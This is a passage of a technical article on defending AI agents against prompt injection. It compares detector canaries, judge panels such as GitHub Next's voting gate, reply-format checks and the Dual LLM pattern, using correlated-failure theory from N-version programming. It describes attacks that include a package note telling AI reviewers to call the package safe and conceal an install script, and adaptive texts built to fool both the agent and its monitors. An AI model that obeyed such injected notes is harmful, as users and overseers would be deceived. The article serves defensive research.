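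But the test used only one search method, with 100 rounds per attack, and it measured how many texts PIShield missed, not how many hijacked the main model. Three of PIShield's six authors had also worked on DataSentinel, which other teams later defeated. PIShield can also flag harmless instructions, because it looks for instructions in the text and doesn't predict whether the main model will follow them.

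### Separating successful attacks from failed ones

Anyone using a canary needs to know how often it misses attacks that would hijack the main model, which is the second factor in the joint-miss formula. An average over all attacks can hide this rate, so Gupta and Tembey (2026) scored five internal-state detectors separately on successful and failed attacks in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

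Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models. Qwen3.6-35B followed the injected instructions in 800 cases and Gemma 4 26B in 569, according to a language model that graded the responses. They compared both groups of attacks with the same 1,000 clean texts. The scores below use the same scale as the BASIS tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
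|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the trusted task to the untrusted text. The exposure probe is a classifier trained to recognise when an agent has just read an injection, and Role Confusion measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message in the model's internal state. All three detected successful attacks better than failed ones. PIShield and J-Lens, which looks for concepts such as "fake" or "injection" in the model's internal state, were better at detecting failed attacks.

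Attention Tracker was far better than PIShield at picking out the attacks that worked on Qwen, but the two scored almost the same when all attacks were combined, at 0.794 and 0.793. On Gemma, the combined scores reverse the order, with 0.935 for PIShield and 0.707 for Attention Tracker.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to the model *recognising* an injection, while the other three respond to the injection *influencing* it. An obvious injection is easy to recognise and easy to resist, but recognition doesn't always lead to resistance. They cite a test in which Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47% of the 634 cases where the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. They also cite BASIS, whose injection-detection classifier scored 1.000 at detection but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed.

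The study is more useful to developers for deciding what to measure than for choosing a detector. Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the detectors to a common format, and they retrained PIShield on 680 pairs of texts instead of the original 20,000 examples. About 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma came from one method of strengthening failed attacks, so the scores may partly reflect that method's style. The scores also measure rankings, so a developer has to choose a threshold before knowing how many attacks will get through.

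*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* does set such a threshold. It tests classifiers similar to the exposure probe on six open models, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. Across the six models, classifiers trained in the usual way caught a median of 79% of successful attacks in those applications and 80% in new ones. An improved version, trained with additional harmless examples and a different fitting method, caught 95% in the training applications and 82% in new ones.

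The same study found that a classifier could score between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test using only the length of the texts and their position in the conversation, with no information from the model. The study also reports that Anthropic already uses injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Neither this study nor Gupta and Tembey's tested an attacker who adapts to the detector, although earlier research has shown that attackers can optimise a text to make the model's internal state look harmless.

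## Why independently built systems fail on the same inputs

MELON runs one model twice because its canary needs to share the main model's weaknesses. A judge canary needs different weaknesses, and developers may hope that a model from another company will have them. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would have different weaknesses too.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions should both fail on only one input in a million. The cost of writing everything several times mostly limited the technique to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have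 begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

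Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The last two rows of this table are derived from the counts Knight and Leveson published.

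| Event, per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 programs fail | 126 | 1,255 |
| Both programs in an average pair fail | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two programs in an average group of three fail | 1.1 | 37 |

More than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. That is about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

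A second program still helped, because the average program failed on 702 inputs per million and, on average, a pair failed together on only about 2% as many. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) emphasise this benefit, which people who cite the experiment against N-version programming often leave out. They also warn that the benefit is an average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

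About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so living far apart didn't keep the students from making the same mistakes.

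### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes their objections at length. They mainly objected that the students had worked too casually, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

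Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. A later UCLA study had found few identical faults, but it did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen without identical faults. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, many of the coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

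Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics came from another experiment. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Nobody in the dispute had data showing that a better development process would make failures independent, although all of these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their particular problem, not that N-version programming was useless.

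Mark Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions make *similar* errors, because different errors leave no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. Joseph's objection has more force for canaries than it had for missiles, because it is often acceptable for a canary system to block a text when something looks wrong. The Airbus A310 took this approach with the two programs that controlled its wing flaps. It disconnected the system if they disagreed, since the aircraft could land safely without it.

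### Difficult inputs

Two programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two versions chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

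P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

where μ is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Independence predicts only μ². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur).

Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.41 on the other 10%. Then

μ = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

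E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

In this example, each version fails on 5% of inputs. If the two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but both fail on about 1.7%. The difference arises because 82% of failures happen on the hard tenth of inputs. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 5% to 34%.

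Very reliable versions can have the same problem, because it depends on how unevenly their failures are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with an average failure rate of 0.02%. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with their assumed spread of difficulty, reaching that rate would take seventeen versions. On any input that defeats more than half of all possible versions, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If θ is 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time and a vote among three fails 65% of the time.

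### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

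P(both fail) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If method B's hard tenth in the example above doesn't overlap with method A's, the two versions fail together on only 0.09% of inputs, which is less often than if their failures were independent.

Negative correlation is harder to achieve in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods using data from the 1986 experiment, and it was positive. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but its errors were deliberately planted, and Littlewood and colleagues call it "rather a contrived one".

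A high failure rate can also outweigh the benefit of low covariance. A method that failed on 40% of inputs, regardless of which were hard for A, would have zero covariance with A. But it would fail together with A on 2% of inputs, more than the 1.7% for two versions that both used A. Similarly, a developer who picks an unusual but poor model as a judge could reduce covariance and still get more joint failures.

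### Judges and probes need opposite things

The same formula applies to a canary if *x* is an attack. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the attack hijacks the main model, *j*(*x*) the chance that a judge calls it safe, and *p*(*x*) the chance that it makes a probe raise an alarm. Assume that once the text is fixed, chance variation in one model's response is unrelated to chance variation in the other's. Then

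P(joint miss with a judge) = E[*m* *j*] = μ_m μ_j + Cov(*m*, *j*)

P(joint miss with a probe) = E[*m*(1 − *p*)] = μ_m(1 − μ_p) − Cov(*m*, *p*)

A judge should make its mistakes on attacks that the main model resists, so its failures should covary negatively with the main model's. A probe should be susceptible to any attack that works on the main model, so for a probe the covariance should be positive.

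The next table uses the earlier numbers. Attacks hijack the main model 5% of the time on average, and most of these hijacks come from one tenth of the attacks. The canary is also hijacked by 5% of attacks. When hijacked, it outputs "safe" if it is used as a judge but triggers an alarm if it is used as a probe.

| Where the canary is weak | Hijacks a judge misses | Hijacks a probe misses |
|---|---|---|
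| The same tenth of attacks as the main model | 34% | 66% |
| Unrelated to the main model's weaknesses | 5% | 95% |
| A different tenth | 2% | 98% |

The probe performs poorly in every case because it succumbs to only 5% of attacks and so rarely raises an alarm. If it succumbed to 90% of attacks in the hard tenth and 50% of the others, it would miss only 17% of hijacks. A probe therefore needs to be susceptible to many attacks, as well as to the right ones.

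The advice to use a canary "as different as possible" from the main model is right for judges, such as the three models from different families that vote in GitHub Next's gate. It is wrong for probes, which benefit from being related to the main model because related models tend to fall for the same attacks.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee average over inputs that arrive at random. An attacker picks the input, so what matters is the worst one that the attacker can find:

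max over *x* of *m*(*x*) *j*(*x*)

In the first row of the table, an average attack hijacks the main model and gets past the judge 1.7% of the time, but an attacker who has learned which attacks are hard to stop can succeed 17% of the time. If the two models have different weak spots, even the best attack succeeds only 0.4% of the time. This protection depends on there being no text that is dangerous to both models. When both run at temperature zero, each text either always works or never does, so the attacker needs only one text that works on both, however rare such texts are.

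Against a probe, the attacker looks for the input *x* that maximizes *m*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)), where *m*(*x*) is the chance that the main model is hijacked and *p*(*x*) is the chance that the probe raises an alarm. If these two chances were always equal, the attacker's best result would be *m*(1 − *m*), which is never more than 25% per attempt and is zero if both models are deterministic, whereas a judge has no such limit. But MELON and known-answer detection give the probe a different prompt from the main model, so neither has a probe that matches the main model this closely.

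Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. They argue that probabilities still make sense when attacks are deliberate, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do next. But they recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, since attackers control the mixture. A judge that misses 1% of plain instructions and 19% of encoded ones has a miss rate of 10% on an even mixture, but 19% once attackers notice the difference and send only encoded ones. The defender would then want a second judge that is especially good at catching encoded instructions, even if its average miss rate is no better than the first judge's.

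*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a stronger approach that is sometimes possible for ordinary software. The system runs automatically modified variants of a program on the same input and watches for differences in behaviour. An attacker has to compromise all the variants at once, but they are designed so that an input that exploits one doesn't exploit another. John Knight, whose experiment twenty years earlier had shown that leaving diversity to chance was not enough, also worked on this system. None of the canaries described so far has a comparable design, because their developers can't list in advance the texts that will hijack a given language model.

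### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
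|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, and on Helm accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models. Buying from two companies may therefore not provide two different models.

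Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again strongly correlated, though people can reasonably disagree about a résumé.

These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure the joint-failure rate, which is how often both are wrong. A judge canary can miss an attack only by calling it safe, so two judges that both miss an attack always agree, even if their misses are independent.

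Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version of κ that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer. They report that leading models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

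Goel and colleagues then tested whether this similarity affects judging. Nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, using 8,707 questions and no answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since similar models may also be more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found the same effect, which they explain by judges marking a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

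A separate study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data and similar training from human feedback may be among the causes. But these correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

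### Ordinary errors and errors under attack

Nobody was trying to mislead the models in these studies. A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, whereas a hijacked model may have all the knowledge the user's task requires and fail because it follows the attacker's instructions. Developers can train a model to resist injections without teaching it more science, which may be why science scores predicted attack success so poorly in Gray Swan's Arena.

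Attacks in the Arena also transferred mostly in one direction, from robust models to vulnerable ones. A symmetric measure such as κ gives each pair of models a single number, so it can't show which of the two should be the canary.

Yang's test of action gates is closer to a judge canary's situation. When one of the two language-model judges missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. That is worse than in the invented example above, even though nobody had designed the actions to defeat both judges.

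The studies of ordinary questions are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, particularly when both are strong. But a developer can estimate the covariance between the failures of a particular main model and canary only by running the same attacks on both.

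## GitHub Next's Canary: three models from different families vote

A judge canary should not share the main model's weaknesses, or it will tend to miss the attacks that succeed against that model. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker could mislead both a main model and a judge of the same kind.

A developer can respond by choosing a judge from another model family. GitHub Next's *Canary*, which is unrelated to the 2023 Python framework of that name, takes a vote among three judges from three different families. GitHub Next's *Research & ideas* page lists Tamás Szabó as the author and dates the post to May 2026, though the post reports results from a test in June.

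### The design

GitHub Next built the gate for agents that read material from strangers, such as software updates, bug reports and support tickets. Developers often put markers around such text and tell the agent to treat it as data. Szabó recommends doing this, but calls it "not a principled trust boundary", so the gate checks the text before the agent sees it. The gate has four parts:

1. A written policy defines what counts as harmful for the task, describes the input, and gives the judges guidance.
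2. An optional pre-check catches obvious cases cheaply. Fixed text patterns raised too many false alarms, so GitHub Next is experimenting with a small trained classifier.
3. Three cheap models, with no tools, each read the input and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless".
4. A coordinator, which is ordinary software, checks that the answers are valid and counts them.

The coordinator blocks the input if the pre-check finds enough evidence or if two judges vote "harmful". Otherwise, it lets the input through if two judges vote "harmless" and blocks it if neither verdict gets two votes. The pre-check can only block, so adding one may cause false alarms but cannot cause a miss.

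### A package update goes through the gate

Szabó's example is a package diff, a list of the changes between two versions of a piece of software. One change is a script that runs during installation, possibly before the user has seen or approved anything. The other adds a note to the documentation asking AI reviewers to call the package safe and not mention the script.

The note is the harm under a prompt-injection policy, because it is meant to control the reviewer's conclusion. It is irrelevant under a malicious-package policy, where the harm is whatever the package does when someone installs it. A developer can switch policies without changing the rest of the gate.

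The choice of policy matters in practice. Szabó cites an incident in which a compromised release of Cline, a coding assistant, differed from the previous version by one line, which installed a separate AI agent on developers' machines. Investigators traced the compromise to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI system had read while sorting issues. A prompt-injection policy should block the title, but only a malicious-package policy covers the one-line update, because the update contains no message to a model.

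Suppose the gate applies the prompt-injection policy to Szabó's example, and the note affects some of the judges.

| Votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Three "harmful" | Blocked |
| Two "harmful", one "harmless" | Blocked, although the note misled one judge |
| One "harmful", one "harmless", one invalid answer | Blocked, because no answer has two votes |
| One "harmful", two "harmless" | Passed to the agent |

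In the last case, the agent receives the whole diff, including the note. If the note also works on the agent, the agent may approve the package without mentioning the script, which would make the attack a joint miss.

The rules are less clear when two models vote "harmless" and the third gives an invalid answer. Szabó writes that the gate treats malformed output as a failure, which suggests that it would block the input. But under the voting rule, two "harmless" votes are enough to let the input through. This ambiguity matters because an invalid answer can be a sign that the model was hijacked.

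### What a one-word verdict prevents

The judges have no tools, so a hijacked judge cannot act on the outside world. It also cannot pass instructions to the agent, because the coordinator accepts only either of two fixed words from it, as Willison's exception for fixed categories requires.

The protection would disappear if a developer forwarded anything else a judge wrote. Szabó tells developers to act on the final decision and not on the judges' reasoning, which implies that reasoning text may exist. If an agent read this text to find out why the gate had blocked something, a hijacked judge could pass it the attacker's instructions. The coordinator also records the input, so another model that later reviews those records might read the attack there.

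None of this guarantees a correct verdict. A judge that votes "harmless" by mistake, or because the injection hijacked it, helps release the original text to the agent.

### Two votes out of three

Requiring two votes is a compromise between missing attacks and blocking clean texts. Suppose each judge misses 10% of attacks and flags 2% of clean texts, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Clean texts blocked |
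|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 10% | 2% |
| Block on one "harmful" vote of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Block on two | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Block on three | 27.1% | Less than 0.001% |

The two-vote rule improves both figures over a single judge. But if all three judges made the same mistakes, every row would show 10% and 2%, and the extra judges would only add cost.

The table also leaves out the main model. GitHub Next's best trio consists of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a developer may well use an agent from one of the same companies. In an extreme case, every attack that hijacks a Claude agent also makes the Claude judge answer "harmless". The gate then blocks such an attack only if both other judges flag it, which happens 81% of the time. The three judges together therefore miss 19% of these attacks, while either of the other two judges alone would miss 10%.

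Real models won't overlap this completely, since text that hijacks an agent may not affect a related model with a different job. But even when the three judges come from different families, one may still be related to the main model. A developer could replace that judge, or require all three to vote "harmless". If the overlap were complete, requiring all three votes would lower the miss rate to 1% but cause more false alarms.

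Little Canary lets messages through when its small model is unavailable. GitHub Next's Canary fails closed, so an attacker who disables its judges gets nothing past them. But anyone who can add suspicious text to a useful document can still get the document blocked. Szabó suggests sending blocked items to quarantine or to a person, so the design works best where a delay is tolerable and someone has time to review them.

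### The evaluation

GitHub Next tested the gate on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The harmful half was 200 malicious Python package diffs collected by DataDog and 95 conversations with injections from Gray Swan's Arena. The harmless half was 200 diffs between versions of ordinary packages and the same 95 conversations with the injections removed. This pairing is a good control because a judge cannot tell the two sets of conversations apart by subject.

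| Setup | Attacks missed, of 295 | Clean inputs blocked, of 295 | Tokens | Price multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 | 0 | 18.8 million | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 0 | 31.3 million | 12.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini | 4 | 3 | 29.9 million | 6.66 |

The multipliers are those GitHub's Copilot service applied to each model call at the time. Szabó warns that these multipliers reflect billing policy, so the trios may not always be cheaper. The trios use more tokens than Opus because three models read every input.

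One extra miss does not show that Opus is safer. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 0.2% to 2.9% for Opus and 0.4% to 3.4% for either trio. The better trio's figures may also overstate its performance, because GitHub Next calls it the "best cheap ensemble" on the same inputs used for the comparison. Opus would also be a questionable judge for an agent that runs on Opus, but this test could not reveal that because it had no main model.

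Three false alarms in 295 is a rate of about 1%. Harmful inputs are usually much rarer than in the test, and if one input in 1,000 is harmful, that rate puts about ten clean items in the review queue for each attack. Even the trio with no false alarms could have a true rate of about 1%.

### Did using three families help?

Szabó concludes that the comparison "suggests that cross-family diversity still matters", but the published numbers can't support or refute this. GitHub Next says it compared single judges with trios, and single-family trios with mixed ones, but it published results only for Opus alone and two mixed trios. By the end of November 2026, GitHub Next had listed no later post on the gate.

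The missing results matter because four misses could mean very different things. A majority vote misses an attack when at least two judges miss it. If each judge misses a share *p* of attacks, independently of the others, then

P(vote misses) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Setting this equal to 4/295 gives *p* ≈ 6.9%, or about 20 missed attacks per judge. The next table shows the average number of misses an independent vote would produce at other values of *p*.

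| Attacks each judge misses, of 295 | Expected misses after an independent vote |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 8.5 |

If each judge missed only six attacks, the four observed misses would be about eleven times the number expected from independent errors, which would be strong evidence that the judges share mistakes. If each missed 30, four would be fewer than independence predicts. Because four is a small count, individual miss rates anywhere from about 3.6% to 11% would be statistically compatible with independence.

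The vote may even have missed more attacks than one of its members. At least two judges must have missed each of the four attacks that got past the majority, but it could have been the same two each time. The third judge could then have caught every attack, including the four on which it was outvoted.

Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5 mini gives slight evidence that voting corrects false alarms. The cheaper trio, with GPT-5 mini, blocked three clean inputs that the original trio passed. If Haiku and Gemini voted the same way in both tests, one of them did not vote "harmless" on each of these inputs, because any input both called harmless would have passed regardless of the GPT model's vote. The other two models in the original trio must have outvoted it, so voting corrected at least three false alarms.

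Each trio missed four attacks, but GitHub Next doesn't say whether they were the same four. If they were, Haiku and Gemini may have both missed all of them, and no third judge could have outvoted them. The gate already reports each judge's vote, so GitHub Next could settle this by publishing the votes. GitHub Next lists tracking correlated failures across model families as future work.

### Evidence from other panels

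Results for two of the same judges come from Singapore's government technology agency. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, used 159 attacks that software had refined against public-service chatbots, and 770 clean messages from real users. They deliberately included clean messages that resemble attacks. These counts follow from the rates they report:

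| Judge | Attacks missed, of 159 | Clean messages flagged, of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 (10.7%) | 28 (3.6%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 27 (17.0%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 (8.2%) | 37 (4.8%) |

All three miss rates are above 6.9%. If GitHub Next's judges had similar miss rates on its inputs, its vote worked at least as well as it would if their misses were independent. But the inputs and instructions were quite different, and two thirds of GitHub Next's harmful inputs were malicious packages, so these rates can't substitute for the data missing from its results.

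Le and colleagues also combined judges, using weighted averages of their scores instead of votes. They measured the results by F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Four of their trios had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two of these trios beat their best single member, but none beat the best pair within it. The best pair overall was GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI, at 0.896. The largest gain over a single judge, from 0.863 to 0.887, came from pairing GPT-5 mini with Anthropic's Haiku. The test included only 159 attacks, so differences this small could easily change in another test.

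*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) more directly supports mixing model families. In preliminary experiments with prompt injections aimed at judges, mixed committees reduced the attacks' success substantially more than single-family committees did. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and Zhang tested all 20 trios of six weak judges on detecting harmful responses from five target models. On several targets, mixed trios raised fewer false alarms than repeated votes by one model. Chen and colleagues recommend such panels for sorting risky cases, not as a complete safeguard.

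Diversity also helps on ordinary questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The improvement was often modest, for example from 9.9 to 9.0 wrong answers per 100 on the MMLU-Pro exam. On the hardest benchmark, wrong answers fell by 4.3 per 100, but the diverse panels left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. GitHub Next's three judges have only two possible answers, so they always produce a majority if every answer is valid. Their disagreement therefore seldom leads to the "unclear" result that would block a text.

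Other measurements suggest that adding judges soon stops helping. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten trios scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, but needed three times as many model runs. A developer who can run one strong judge from an unrelated family may have little reason to run three weaker ones instead.

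In the study of action gates, Yang found significant correlations within all six pairs of the four judges, including the pairs that combined a GPT model with a Claude model. By Yang's measure, two judges provided only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers of protection, while one judge plus a set of fixed rules provided 1.9 to 2.1. Yang also counted how many more harmful actions each possible panel of three judges would catch with one added layer. Across the four panels, the rules added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22.

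Those totals treat a judge's request for human review as a miss. Counting these requests as catches, which is closer to failing closed, reduced the totals to 31 for the rules and 21 for the judge. Either way, a pre-check that isn't a language model may add more than another model's vote would. GitHub Next is replacing the fixed patterns in its pre-check with a trained classifier because the patterns caused false alarms. Nobody has yet shown whether the classifier's mistakes will be as unrelated to the judges' mistakes as those of Yang's rules were.

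### Easy injections and fixed attacks

GitHub Next tested its gate on the 95 injections that Dziemian and colleagues published. None of these had worked on the closed models Dziemian and colleagues tested, which included Haiku 4.5, one of GitHub Next's judges. The test therefore shows how well the gate recognises injections that closed models of that generation already resisted, but not how well it recognises ones that would have hijacked them. The second factor in the joint-miss formula remains unknown for an agent that runs on one of those models.

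GitHub Next also doesn't say how many of the four misses were injections and how many were malicious packages. If all four were injections, the gate missed 4.2% of the 95 injections. If none were, it caught all of them, but catching 95 relatively easy injections would be weak evidence of a low miss rate.

An adaptive attacker would look for a text that hijacks the agent and that any two of the three judges label "harmless". When Nasr and colleagues tested four stand-alone detectors against adaptive attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71%, and combining detectors did not solve the problem. GitHub Next's judges are much larger models than most of those detectors, so their failure rates may differ, but GitHub Next has not reported testing them against adaptive attacks.

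Publishing each judge's results would not replace such a test. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven jailbreak defences against attackers who knew the defences. They estimated the combined protection from measurements of each defence alone, then attacked the whole system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than the estimate predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. One defence let through 3% of attacks from one kind of attacker and 19% from another.

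A trio's performance can also change without any action by the developer or an attacker. Yang requested a particular Claude Opus model as a judge, but a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the response naming the model that had answered. A developer who has chosen three models because they make different mistakes needs to log that field for every vote and repeat the tests when the model changes.

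## Canary agents that pass on what they read

A reader canary has to give the main model a summary, a price or an address from the untrusted text, whereas a judge canary can answer in one word, as GitHub Next's judges do. A hijacked reader could put the attacker's instructions into its output. Some developers check the form of the output before forwarding it, while others build the system so that the main model never reads the output.

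### A strict reply format

Schema Strict, a protocol released in February 2026, checks the form. The canary is an agent that reads untrusted text and replies to another agent in JSON, a common format for structured data. sibyllinesoft's *Sigil*, the project's code and test set, lists the signs of hijacking that ordinary software looks for:

- The reply breaks the required structure.
- The reply lacks the nonce, a random string that the canary has to repeat.
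- The reply's fingerprint, a value that the canary derives from its own reply, does not match the rest.

An injection that distracts the canary from its instructions will often cause one of these faults, which the software can detect without relying on a model's judgment.

The project's write-up reports a test with 45 attacks on four models. Without the protocol, up to 40% of propagation attacks escaped, which means the injection reached the next agent through the canary's reply. With the protocol, none escaped. But the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet was 4.4% (two of 45 attacks) both with and without the protocol.

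The fall from 40% to zero is based on only five attacks. Sigil has nine categories of five attacks each, and propagation is one category, so 40% is two attacks. If the true escape rate under the protocol were 45%, a test with five attacks would find no escapes about one time in twenty. Many of the attacks also come from older public collections such as TensorTrust, whose writers had no reason to write attacks that would pass these checks.

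An adaptive attacker would have a reason to make the canary send a false reply that passes these checks. The canary reads the nonce in the same prompt as the untrusted text, the same weakness that let attacks defeat known-answer detection. The fingerprint shows only that the parts of a reply agree with each other, so a false reply can have a correct fingerprint. Suppose an invoice is for €900 and an injection makes the canary report €9,000. The reply can have the right structure, nonce and fingerprint, and the next agent will pay €9,000. If the format includes a free-text field, that field can also carry an instruction in valid JSON.

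### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison's Dual LLM pattern assumes that an attack may already have hijacked the canary, his quarantined model, which has no tools. The main model is a planner, which has the tools and takes instructions from the user. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes references between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

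1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner tells the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller stores the email without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
5. The controller puts the real email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
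6. The planner tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

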